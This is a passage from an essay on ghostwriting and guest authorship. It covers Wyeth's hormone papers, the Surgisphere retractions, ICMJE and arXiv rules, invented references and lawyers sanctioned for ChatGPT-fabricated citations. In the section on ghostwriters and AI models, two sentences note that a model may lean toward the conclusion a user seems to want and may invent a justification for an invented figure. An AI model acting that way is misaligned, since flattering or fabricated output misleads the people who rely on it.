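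A company called DesignWrite wrote the first draft and sent it to Wyeth. After working Wyeth's comments into a second draft, it sent the approved text to the academic whose name would go on it. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped submit to a journal. DesignWrite received $25,000 for each of four trial reports and initially priced 20 planned reviews at $20,000 each. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for these articles. They presumably took part because it gave them another publication for little work.

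Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, described the service to Leiblum, a prospective author, by saying "we become your postdocs!" and promised her complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors in the material and too much emphasis on hormones as an explanation for sexual problems after menopause. She refused to be an author until DesignWrite made her numerous changes. Although Leiblum caught these errors, Fugh-Berman includes the published article among those that carried Wyeth's marketing messages.

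Wyeth's planners generally accepted revisions that did not change a paper's message. They let one author shorten a paper on bone loss for a practical audience, provided that it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. Another author tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author.

Somebody else had usually decided what a paper would argue before the academics saw a draft. At a planning meeting in 2000, participants suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, contributed to breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions included reasons why progestins might not contribute to it. The paper was published under Eden's name in 2003 and described the epidemiological results as "inconsistent". A year earlier, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had found that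 hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

The bias in a paper like this lies in which studies the writer chose and how much weight each received, so an expert could check every reference and find that each one exists and supports the sentence citing it. To detect the bias, the expert has to know the literature well enough to notice what is missing, just as an engineer reviewing finished plans has to notice a missing safety feature. The expert also has to be somewhat willing to upset the people who supplied the draft.

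Peer review was less of a safeguard because DesignWrite's ghostwriters also answered the reviewers. When one reviewer wanted a statement revised that said there was no definitive causal link between oestrogen and breast cancer, the ghostwriters replied that the suggestion was "not justified".

Fugh-Berman concludes that marketing messages in respected journals almost certainly contributed to millions of women taking hormones without a medical reason. Ghostwriting was only one part of Wyeth's marketing, so its separate effect on prescriptions is unknown. But Wyeth clearly expected the articles to matter. It paid $413,140.60 for a meeting on breast health, the resulting journal supplement, and accreditation that let doctors earn education credits. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. Listing academics as authors also had a regulatory use, because the FDA restricts how companies promote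 their drugs but does not treat journal articles as promotion.

### Surgisphere and the data nobody could check

Academics who write their own papers can still put their names to material they have not checked. In May 2020, Mandeep Mehra, a prominent heart specialist at Harvard, was first author on two papers on COVID-19. Both relied on patient data from Surgisphere, a small company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was a co-author.

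The *Lancet* paper, published on 22 May, linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused its trials of the drug, and France's regulator suspended recruitment to trials there. According to MyJoyOnline, the other paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that certain blood pressure drugs did not appear to increase the risk of death among COVID-19 patients.

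Nearly 200 scientists soon signed an open letter questioning the methods and plausibility of the *Lancet* data. Reporters at *The Guardian* then found, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that several Surgisphere staff lacked scientific credentials and that one appeared to be a science fiction writer. Desai's three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper commissioned an independent review. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in EAN's *Retraction hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment*, Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset because of client agreements and confidentiality requirements.

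Both papers were retracted about two weeks after the *Lancet* paper appeared. According to ContagionLive, the authors explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data". This could mean that some authors saw the data or that none did. The Hospitalist reports that the academic co-authors apparently had no access. Mehra apologised in a statement to ThePrint and said that he "did not do enough to ensure that the data source was appropriate".

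The academics could have read these papers in full and interpreted the tables expertly, but they could not verify the results without the data. Readers who saw a Harvard professor's name would reasonably have assumed that somebody at a university had examined the data.

In *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, Offord quotes Mario Malički, an editor of a journal on research integrity, who asked how the *Lancet*'s editors and reviewers, including a statistical reviewer, had missed what other researchers saw once the paper was out. Part of the reason may be that a journal has only a few reviewers, while thousands of people read a paper that stops clinical trials, and some of them know what hospital records normally look like. Most papers never attract that much attention.

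*The Lancet* now requires a declaration that more than one author has directly accessed and verified the data. If the research involves a company and academics, one of those authors must be an academic. This rule is better than a general promise to be accountable because it specifies what the signer must do before signing.

The World Health Organization decided on 4 June to continue its hydroxychloroquine trial. *COVID-19 therapeutics* records that a day later, investigators in the separate RECOVERY trial stopped enrolling hospital patients for hydroxychloroquine because the drug had not reduced deaths. Interrupting the trials therefore probably did patients little harm, but nobody could have known that at the time.

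### Consequences for the named authors

Merck set up a $4.85 billion fund to settle claims that Vioxx had harmed patients, without admitting that the drug had caused injuries or deaths. The claims did not concern who had written the papers. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Merck to respond to the *JAMA* articles, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008). DeAngelis and her deputy, Phil Fontanarosa, called guest authorship "unprofessional and demeaning" in an editorial quoted in The Chronicle of Higher Education. One of their eleven proposed reforms was that sponsors should not be solely or primarily responsible for collecting the data, analysing them and preparing the manuscript.

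The academics named as authors seem to have suffered little beyond bad publicity. In 2011, *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* proposed making guest authors liable for fraud, which would have given them a reason to refuse. The next year, *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* reported that "little has changed" over a decade of growing complaints.

Clear penalties are hard to identify in the Surgisphere case too. According to The American Bazaar, the University of Utah and one co-author, Amit Patel, agreed to end his adjunct appointment, but a spokesperson would not say whether the retractions were the reason.

 

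Offord reports in *Physician Behind Surgisphere Scandal Switches Medical Licenses* that Desai gave up his Illinois medical licence while several malpractice lawsuits were pending, obtained one in Ohio, and then asked Ohio to inactivate it. Mehra is still a professor at Harvard. The retractions were quick and public, which is a real harm to a scientist, but they affected authors who had admitted the problem.

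### How common guest and ghost authors are

Lawsuits reveal only the practices of companies that were sued, so they cannot show how common guest authorship is. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed corresponding authors for 896 articles published in 2008 in six leading journals, including *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, and 630 replied. Their answers indicated that 21.0% of their articles had an honorary author, a ghost author or both, down from 29.2% in a similar survey of articles from 1996.

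Most of the improvement was in ghost authorship, which fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Honorary authorship changed little, from 19.3% to 17.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both were more common in original research than in reviews or editorials. The survey relied on authors to report problems with their own papers, so the true figures may well be higher, especially for ghostwriting that a guest author had agreed to hide.

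The best later estimate covers honorary authors only. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, pooled results from 19 surveys, each of which asked researchers about one particular publication. The answer depended heavily on the question:

| What the surveys asked | Share reporting an honorary co-author | Surveys | Respondents |
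|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any co-author had contributed too little, with no criteria given | 26% | 6 | 2,758 |
| The same, with reference to the ICMJE's authorship criteria | 18% | 11 | 4,272 |
| Which tasks each co-author had done, which the researchers then compared with the criteria | 51% | 15 | 5,111 |

The last question counted co-authors who had only done things like obtaining funding, recruiting patients or reviewing the manuscript. Many respondents evidently worked with such people but did not consider them honorary authors. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated the quality of all the results as low or critically low, and most surveys had response rates below 50%. This evidence supports no estimate more precise than a range from about a fifth to a half.

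Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, compared trial protocols with the resulting publications rather than relying on people to admit to ghost authorship. They found ghost authors in 33 of 44 industry-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Most of the unnamed authors were statisticians. The study's definition of ghost authorship was broad, and the trials are now old, but the result suggests that surveys miss many cases. It also means that the person who best understood the numbers was often not listed among the authors accountable for them.

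### Ghostwriters and AI models

Merck's lawyer compared a hired writer to a research assistant, and Mittleman compared hers to postdocs. NSPE's ethics board similarly likened directing an AI tool to directing an intern. These comparisons assume that the senior person sets the task and the junior carries it out. But on Wyeth's papers, the writers and the company had usually chosen the topic, the argument and the evidence before the professor became involved.

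Someone who asks a model for a literature review and then edits it can be in much the same position as Wyeth's authors, because the model has already chosen which studies to include and emphasise. Leiblum's experience suggests that a diligent editor will correct false statements in such a draft but may leave its slant in place. The remedy is to decide what the paper should argue, and which evidence it must address, before asking for a draft.

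The comparison fails because ghostwriting for drug companies had a commercial motive that AI drafting normally lacks. DesignWrite's drafts were consistently slanted towards selling Wyeth's products. A model's draft of a paper on groundwater normally promotes no product, and its mistakes are less likely to favour one company, though it may lean towards whatever conclusion the user seems to want. Disclosure is therefore less useful for AI-drafted work. A doctor who learned that Wyeth had paid for a review could discount its reassurances about breast cancer in particular, but a reader who learns that a model drafted a paper knows only that there may be errors somewhere.

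Wyeth's guest authors also had less control than most people who use AI. A researcher can tell a model to rewrite the argument or can discard the draft, and can disclose the model's role in a sentence. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* treats it as a lesser concern when a research group hires a writer but keeps control of its data and final analysis, and says the writer's role should be acknowledged. Ordinary AI drafting by researchers is closer to that arrangement than to Wyeth's. But acknowledging the model's role doesn't prevent invented references, so researchers still have to check the references.

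Surgisphere is a closer parallel to AI hallucination than the ghostwriting cases are. The co-authors published detailed, plausible results from a source they could not inspect. But they could demand the data from Desai, and his company's refusal gave them reason to doubt the results. A model asked to justify an invented figure may instead invent a justification.

If a drug company uses a model to do DesignWrite's job, secrecy and commercial motive return. Gerald Burr of Wyeth once suggested giving the ghostwriter's original draft, without the previous author's changes, to new authors to adapt under their own names. Wyeth needed a writer for each original and risked publishing similar articles. A model could write a different version for every professor on the list in an afternoon, with no shared wording for anyone to notice.

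## Authorship rules applied to AI-written research

Calling someone a guest author presupposes a rule about who deserves to be an author. In medicine the rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and editors now have to apply it to papers that AI models helped to write. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

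- making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that questions about its accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation and an answer

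People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, general supervision of a research group and help with the writing do not by themselves qualify someone as an author. Most of Wyeth's academics commented on a finished draft and approved it, so they would not have met the contribution criterion.

ICMJE added accountability to its authorship criteria in August 2013. ICMJE (2013) explained that some authors, when asked about possible misconduct, had said they took no part in that section of the paper and told the questioner to ask someone else. Under the new criterion, any problem with a paper is by definition every author's problem. A clinician who designed a trial and treated its patients may still rely on a co-author's statistics, but must have full confidence in that co-author and must help to resolve any question about the analysis.

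The research ethicist Segerdahl (2018) tried to put the accountability criterion into his own words and could not. This may be partly because the criterion describes a future duty, so an author who has verified nothing can sincerely agree to look into any questions that come up.

ICMJE also lets authors rely on confidence in their colleagues, which NSPE's ethics board did not accept from the chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans. The difference is defensible, because a statistician who is a co-author has also signed the paper and answers for the statistics, while only the chief engineer had sealed the plans. A model cannot take the statistician's place. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, and it tells human authors to review and edit a model's output carefully.

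### Recording who did what

ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part of a paper. Many journals now publish this information using CRediT (Contributor Role Taxonomy), a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, validation, supervision, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. An honest CRediT statement on Merck's Alzheimer's paper would have shown readers that Merck employees wrote the first draft.

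CRediT describes contributions but does not certify that anyone checked the result. The role closest to checking is validation, which NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines as verifying that results and other research outputs can be reproduced. From a name beside "validation", readers can learn that this person did some checking, but not what the person compared with what, how much of the work the check covered, or whether anything failed. The definitions do not require a team to assign anyone the role, and NISO states that CRediT is not designed to determine authorship.

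No CRediT role covers checking a model's draft against its sources. "Reviewing and editing" includes critical review, commentary and revision, but a colleague can do all of these without opening the references. Still, if a paper lists nobody under "validation", a sceptical reader can at least tell that nobody claims to have reproduced the results.

### The January 2026 changes

ICMJE (2026) announced two new sections in January, Section V on AI and Section III.L.2 on authors' access to data.

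Section V applies to editors and reviewers as well as authors. All three should disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. Editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to a system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. Authors should disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and any use of AI for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source, and warns that failing to disclose the use of AI "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

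The section has a specific warning for authors who hide their use of a model but none for authors who disclose it and then check nothing. Authors who skip the check would be ignoring the instruction to review the output carefully, but an editor would have trouble proving it unless the paper contained a visible error.

ICMJE's rule on data, in its *Clinical Trials* chapter, is more concrete. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Research agreements with sponsors should guarantee this access, and editors may ask which authors had it. Surgisphere's co-authors would not have met this standard, though their studies were not clinical trials. *The Lancet*'s rule is stricter, because authors must declare that they verified the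 data, while ICMJE requires only that they were able to.

Section V would be stronger with a similar rule for text. Editors could then ask which author had opened each cited paper, just as they can now ask who had seen the data.

### One author and one prompt

Suppose a cardiologist asks a model, in one sentence, for a review of treatments for high blood pressure. The cardiologist reads the result once, likes it, and submits it as sole author with a line disclosing the use of a model. A colleague also uses a model, but first decides what the review should argue and which trials it must cover, and then checks the draft against those trials.

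| Criterion | The cardiologist | The colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Doubtful, since choosing a topic adds little to the conception | Met |
| Drafting or critical review | Not met, since one approving read is not a critical review | Met by critical review |
| Final approval | Met | Met |
| Accountability | Met as a promise, though the cardiologist may be unable to explain the paper | Met |

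The cardiologist clearly meets only the two criteria that take no work. Under a strict reading, the review has no author, because the model cannot be one and the cardiologist does not qualify. ICMJE does not say what a journal should do with such a paper. In practice, the journal would probably publish it under the cardiologist's name, since ICMJE leaves the authors to decide who qualifies and tells editors not to arbitrate. A sole author makes that decision alone and benefits from it, whereas somebody on a team of six may object to a guest author.

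The cardiologist could convincingly claim to have contributed the paper's conception if the question were original. Good papers sometimes begin with one well-chosen question, and ICMJE sets no minimum length for a conception. But "review the treatments for high blood pressure" is not an original question.

Critical review will become harder to demonstrate as models improve. In 2013 the criterion was drafting the work or "revising" it critically, and the current version uses "reviewing" instead. Someone who studies an excellent draft and finds nothing to change can therefore qualify, which seems right, but they leave no more evidence of review than someone who never read it. Engineering boards face the same difficulty when a set of plans needs no corrections.

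### Counting invented references

Invented references are the best evidence that authors have skipped a check, because looking up a reference takes a minute or two. In the audit described earlier, Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025 invented references accounted for 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law working papers.

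A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published another audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team ran an automated system on 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the 97.1 million references it could check, 4,046 were probably fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

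Topaz's totals come to about one fake in 24,000 references, while the other audit's 0.27% is about one in 370. Some of the gap arises because Topaz's total covers three years and the other figure covers a single late month. Most of it probably arises because Topaz's team excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which Practical Neurology lists among the audit's limitations. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so many fakes would have been excluded before the check began. The team also estimated how often its flags were correct but not how many fakes it missed. Its figures are good evidence of a steep rise but a poor guide to the total number of fakes.

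Computer scientists publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audited the final versions of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at USENIX Security. The audit tool, RefChecker, looks for each reference in several databases, then searches the web for any it cannot find. The audit counted only references that cite nonexistent works or list substantially wrong authors, and ignored slips such as an incorrect year. In 2025, about one paper in twenty at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two such references. Some award-winning papers had them too.

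*Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) notes that an earlier independent analysis had found at least 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers with an invented reference. That number was evidently a minimum, since NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year and one in twenty is far more than 53. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports about 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences, half of them from EMNLP 2025.

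So the people best placed to understand hallucination still publish many invented references. Experience with research seems to help more than experience with AI. Zhao and colleagues compared papers with invented references to similar papers without them, and found that on arXiv the last-named author had 62.1% fewer earlier publications when the paper contained invented references. The rate of invented references also fell sharply as teams grew, perhaps because more people looked at the references or because large teams tend to include experienced researchers. The data do not separate these two explanations.

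Looking up a reference is also becoming a less reliable check. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. An author who searches for an invented title may find an entry for it and feel reassured. Opening the paper itself avoids this problem.

### Penalties at conferences

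The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) took the firmest action, rejecting more than 100 papers already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited non-existent work. The organisers found the citations while checking the papers' final versions. According to ACL, software flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed that each one did not exist. The rule applied whether a person or a model had invented the reference. ACL later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

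All of those papers had passed peer review. Reviewers had caught many other invented references earlier, but the organisers needed a systematic search to find the rest. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired a company to look for fabricated citations during review. ICLR also rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it, and holds authors responsible for what the models write.

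Researchers disagree about how severely to punish one invented reference. Jessica lists the options as rejecting the paper, retracting it if it has been published, or letting the authors correct it, and her sarcastic title makes fairly clear that she opposes leniency. One argument for leniency is that a theorem or experiment may be sound even if one of the paper's sixty references is invented. Those who favor severity can reply that readers cannot repeat most experiments and must trust the authors to have been careful. An invented reference shows that the authors were careless about something easy, which makes it more likely that they were careless about something hard. That argument supports checking the rest of the paper closely, and rejecting it when nobody has time to do so. Retracting a paper whose results hold up would also punish its readers.

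### arXiv's ban and its submission cap

arXiv does not peer-review papers. Volunteer moderators look at each submission briefly before it goes online. Under its policy, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all the contents, however they were generated, and authors must report significant use of AI.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for breaking this rule. 404 Media reports that it applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. His examples were invented references, a leftover remark from the model offering to make changes, and a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. The authors receive a one-year ban. After that, according to Tay, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Tay adds that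 Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026).

Dietterich reasoned that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This goes too far logically, since a paper with one bad reference can still contain a sound theorem, as noted above. It is easier to defend as a policy for volunteers who have a few minutes per paper.

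The Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* sums up a common reaction to the ban. Moderation did miss many invented references before the ban. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and found that by August 2025 their rate of invented references was 4.5 times that of accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. But moderators were not systematically checking reference lists at the time, and doing so is now cheap. One scan by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents a paper. At that price, arXiv could screen a month's submissions for under $2,000, though people would still need to confirm what the software flags.

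So arXiv could enforce the ban against invented references, but enforcing it against unchecked analysis or a misdescribed source would be much harder, because those errors look like ordinary mistakes. Authors can also buy the four-cent check. Once they all do, moderators will no longer be able to infer much from a clean reference list about whether anyone read the paper.

On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

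The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), who objects that arXiv is letting volunteers' spare time determine how much science enters the record each month. The post opens by disclosing that Claude organised it from a rant and that Avasthi then argued with the draft and revised it.

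Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that the server received a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But a cap on prolific individuals can do little to slow growth if most of it comes from many people each submitting one or two papers.

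Avasthi's complaint is accurate, whatever one thinks of the cap. As AI makes papers quicker to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck. The same can happen inside a laboratory if a model suggests hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. A longer list of untested ideas does no harm unless people publish from it without doing the tests.

### Proofs that no human has followed

Mathematics has a partial way out of this bottleneck. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so if it accepts a thousand pages from an AI model, the theorem is proved even if no human has followed the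 argument.

Lean verifies that the formal statement in the file follows from the axioms, and it does this more reliably than a tired referee. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

The twin prime conjecture shows how the two can differ. The conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One could try to express this by saying that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4. On paper that is correct, because two large primes can't differ by 1, so a squared difference of at most 4 means a difference of exactly 2.

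Suppose someone writes the same line in Lean and declares p and q to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger one from a smaller one as 0. If p = 101 and q = 997, Lean computes p − q as 0, and 0² is less than 4. The same happens for any two primes if the smaller comes first, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved. Declaring p and q to be integers fixes the problem.

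A person checking a Lean proof has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. Errors in definitions can be easy to miss. For example, if a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, any theorem about all such objects is true but worthless. The checker should also make sure that the proof assumes no extra axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Lean can quickly list the axioms behind a theorem.

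This checking is usually far less work than following the proof. A long proof may establish a five-line statement, built from definitions in a shared library that many mathematicians have already examined. When the theorem needs new definitions, the checker needs expert knowledge and possibly several days. Software can help but cannot settle whether the formal code matches what mathematicians mean by a phrase, because it has only the code.

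Lean also doesn't check the rest of the paper. A paper with a machine-checked theorem can still have an invented reference in its introduction, or present a result published in 1974 as new. Few fields can use this method. A proof checker could confirm the arithmetic in the Vioxx papers but not which patients had died.

### Whose name goes on the proof

When a model finds a proof and Lean checks it, the people involved may have contributed very little to the argument. Mathematicians disagree about whom to credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

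Anthropic's practice gives readers the most information about where a proof came from. If Claude found the argument, crediting it to a mathematician instead would repeat what Wyeth did with its professors. But Claude cannot answer for the paper if the formal statement turns out to be wrong. ICMJE would not allow Claude to be listed as an author for that reason, though its rules are for medical journals. arXiv also tells authors not to list AI language tools.

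A company can answer for a paper by correcting it, paying for any harm it causes, and responding to questions about it ten years later. But readers cannot tell from the company's name which person, if any, compared the formal statement with the claim. ICMJE allows a group to sign under a collective name but expects it to identify the members who take responsibility.

The Leiden Declaration's position keeps a person on the byline, so readers have someone to ask. This works well when a mathematician chose the problem, guided the model and understood the result, but if the problem was already famous and people only started the program, the only people who can be credited have a weak claim to credit.

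Much of the dispute arises because a byline has always given both credit and responsibility, and with these proofs the two can belong to different parties. Papers could list the model that found the proof on one line and, on another, the person who read the formal statement and its definitions and confirmed that they match the theorem in the title. A reader with doubts about the theorem would then know whom to write to, even if mathematicians still disagreed about the credit.

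## Five lawyers who signed one AI-drafted brief

Mathematicians can still argue about what they promise by putting their names on a paper, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure defines what lawyers in US federal courts certify. Under Rule 11(b), anyone who signs, files or later argues for a document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal contentions are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing the law. Lawyers who sign therefore vouch for work done before signing, whereas medical authors who accept accountability mainly promise to deal with questions afterwards.

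Judges generally apply an objective test, asking whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so an honest mistake can still violate Rule 11. The duty is also nondelegable, so a signer who relies on someone else to make the inquiry remains responsible for it. Unlike responsible charge in engineering, Rule 11 does not require the signer to have directed the drafting. A lawyer may sign a brief that a trainee, another firm or an AI model wrote, provided the inquiry takes place.

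On 2 February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas applied these principles in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026) to five lawyers who had signed the same two filings without checking the case law.

### The citations in the Lexos filings

Lexos owns patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website, and it sued the retailer Overstock for infringing them. Lexos's technical expert, Samuel Russ, had used only the first half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony and argued that Lexos could not prove infringement without it. Lexos filed two responses on 7 July 2025, one defending Russ and the other opposing judgment without a trial.

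Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven faulty passages in the first response, involving eleven cases. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist. Its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. The other ten cases were real, but the response attributed quotations to them that they do not contain or misdescribed what they decided. For instance, it cited *AVM v. Intel* to show that courts should leave flaws in an expert's report to cross-examination, but the court in that case had excluded both experts. Someone who checked only that each case existed would have found the problem with *Hockett* and a wrong reference for *AVM*, but missed the other errors.

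Overstock's lawyers listed the errors in a table attached to their reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected version. Robinson did not learn of the problem until months afterwards, when she came to decide the motions, because nothing in the court's list of filings mentioned misconduct. In December she ordered all five signers to explain themselves under penalty of perjury.

### What each signer had done

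Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11 and publicly admonished every one of them. The other sanctions varied.

| Signer | Role | Work on the response defending Russ | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Outside co-counsel and main drafter | Took case law from ChatGPT and did not check it | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, a report to his state disciplinary authorities, and written checking procedures |
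| Christopher Joe | Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine and written checking procedures for his firm |
| Kenneth Kula | Senior lawyer at Joe's firm | Never looked at it | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas | Read all of it and checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Associate at Joe's firm | Added exhibit numbers and fixed small errors | None |

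Seth had practised law for more than thirty years. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, circulated a draft, and then told the model to write an order in his client's favour as if it were a judge. His mother and aunt were dying at the time. He said he had meant to check the citations, and either believed he had or was too distracted to do it. Robinson was sympathetic, but noted that he could have asked a colleague for help or the court for more time. She considered it an aggravating circumstance that he had used a tool he admitted he did not understand.

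Seth also protested that he had written about 95% of the document himself. Robinson did not believe the figure, and the share of words is a poor measure anyway, because ChatGPT had supplied every citation except the generic ones on the standard for expert evidence. Every citation it supplied had problems. The human-written part was either generic or cited no authority.

Joe and Kula pointed out that their firm already banned AI platforms for writing court documents. But Seth worked elsewhere, so the ban did not apply to him, and Joe did not explain how the firm enforced it. Both men seem to have treated the ban as a reason not to check. Robinson remarked that they could easily have avoided the risk by not signing. Seth's promise never again to use AI to find cases did not impress her either, because it did not include checking anything.

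Cooper's conduct is the most instructive for anyone who reviews AI drafts. Lawyers from outside Kansas have to file through local counsel, whose name lends the document some credibility with the court. Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due, read them in full and understood the arguments. He did not check the citations because none caught his attention. In an earlier filing in the same case, he had noticed an incomplete citation, looked up the decision and corrected it. Checking only what looked wrong had caught that ordinary slip, but it could not catch invented material that came with volume and page numbers.

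Doell's superiors had told him to make limited edits to Seth's work and not to review its substance. Robinson held that he had still signed without a reasonable inquiry, but she thought his superiors had put him in an untenable position. Doell was an associate being asked to sign the work of a man with thirty years' experience whom nobody expected him to question.

Joe and Kula paid three times as much as Cooper. Robinson counted it in Cooper's favour that he had read the filings, but gave heavy weight to what he did after the errors came out. Cooper accepted that he had a duty to check, his firm wrote new rules, and he barred himself from acting as local counsel for a year. Joe and Kula admitted no breach. The difference is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a repetition, though Cooper's reading had stopped none of the errors.

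The errors also harmed Lexos and Overstock. Robinson struck out the response and let Lexos refile it without the faulty material. The refiled version had three case citations and nothing specific to the dispute about Russ. Lexos, which had not known about the AI, had to defend its main expert with hardly any legal authority. Overstock had paid its lawyers to find the errors, and Robinson could not order Lexos's lawyers to reimburse it, because Rule 11 does not let a court award legal fees when it acts on its own initiative.

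### Does every signer have to open every case?

For a lawyer in Kula's position, it ought to be enough to ask which person checked the citations and look at that person's marked-up copies, although the order does not guarantee this. Robinson described the lawyers' failure to devise a system for checking their filings as collective, and she quoted a precedent condemning "blind reliance" on a colleague. A signer who has looked at the marked-up copies is not relying blindly. But Robinson also faulted Cooper for not confirming the authorities himself, so the order can be read as imposing a duty that nobody can delegate. Taken literally, that duty would require all five lawyers to look up the same eleven cases at the client's expense.

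Zhao and colleagues found that larger teams of researchers publish fewer invented references. But extra names help only if somebody does the checking. In the Lexos filings, Joe, Kula and Cooper each assumed that the drafters had done it, and Doell had instructions not to.

### Sixteen fabricated quotations about sanctions

Sixteen days after the Kansas order, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, sanctioned Heather Hersh, who had signed a reply brief alone. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026) found that Hersh had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had not verified it.

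The appeal was about a lawyer's duty to investigate. A trial judge had ordered Hersh's colleague Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay roughly $33,000 for suing without even a minimal inquiry into the client's claims. Hersh's brief against that penalty contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Several of the fabricated quotations were about the law of sanctions, including one on Rule 11 that the brief attributed to the US Supreme Court. The brief also described an appeals court as having reversed a sanction that it had affirmed. Two of the false statements concerned the record of the case itself, so checking a database of cases could not have exposed them. Hersh wrote that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, when the opposing lender had, and she misreported the lender's own brief with a made-up quotation from it. Jaffer still won the appeal in January.

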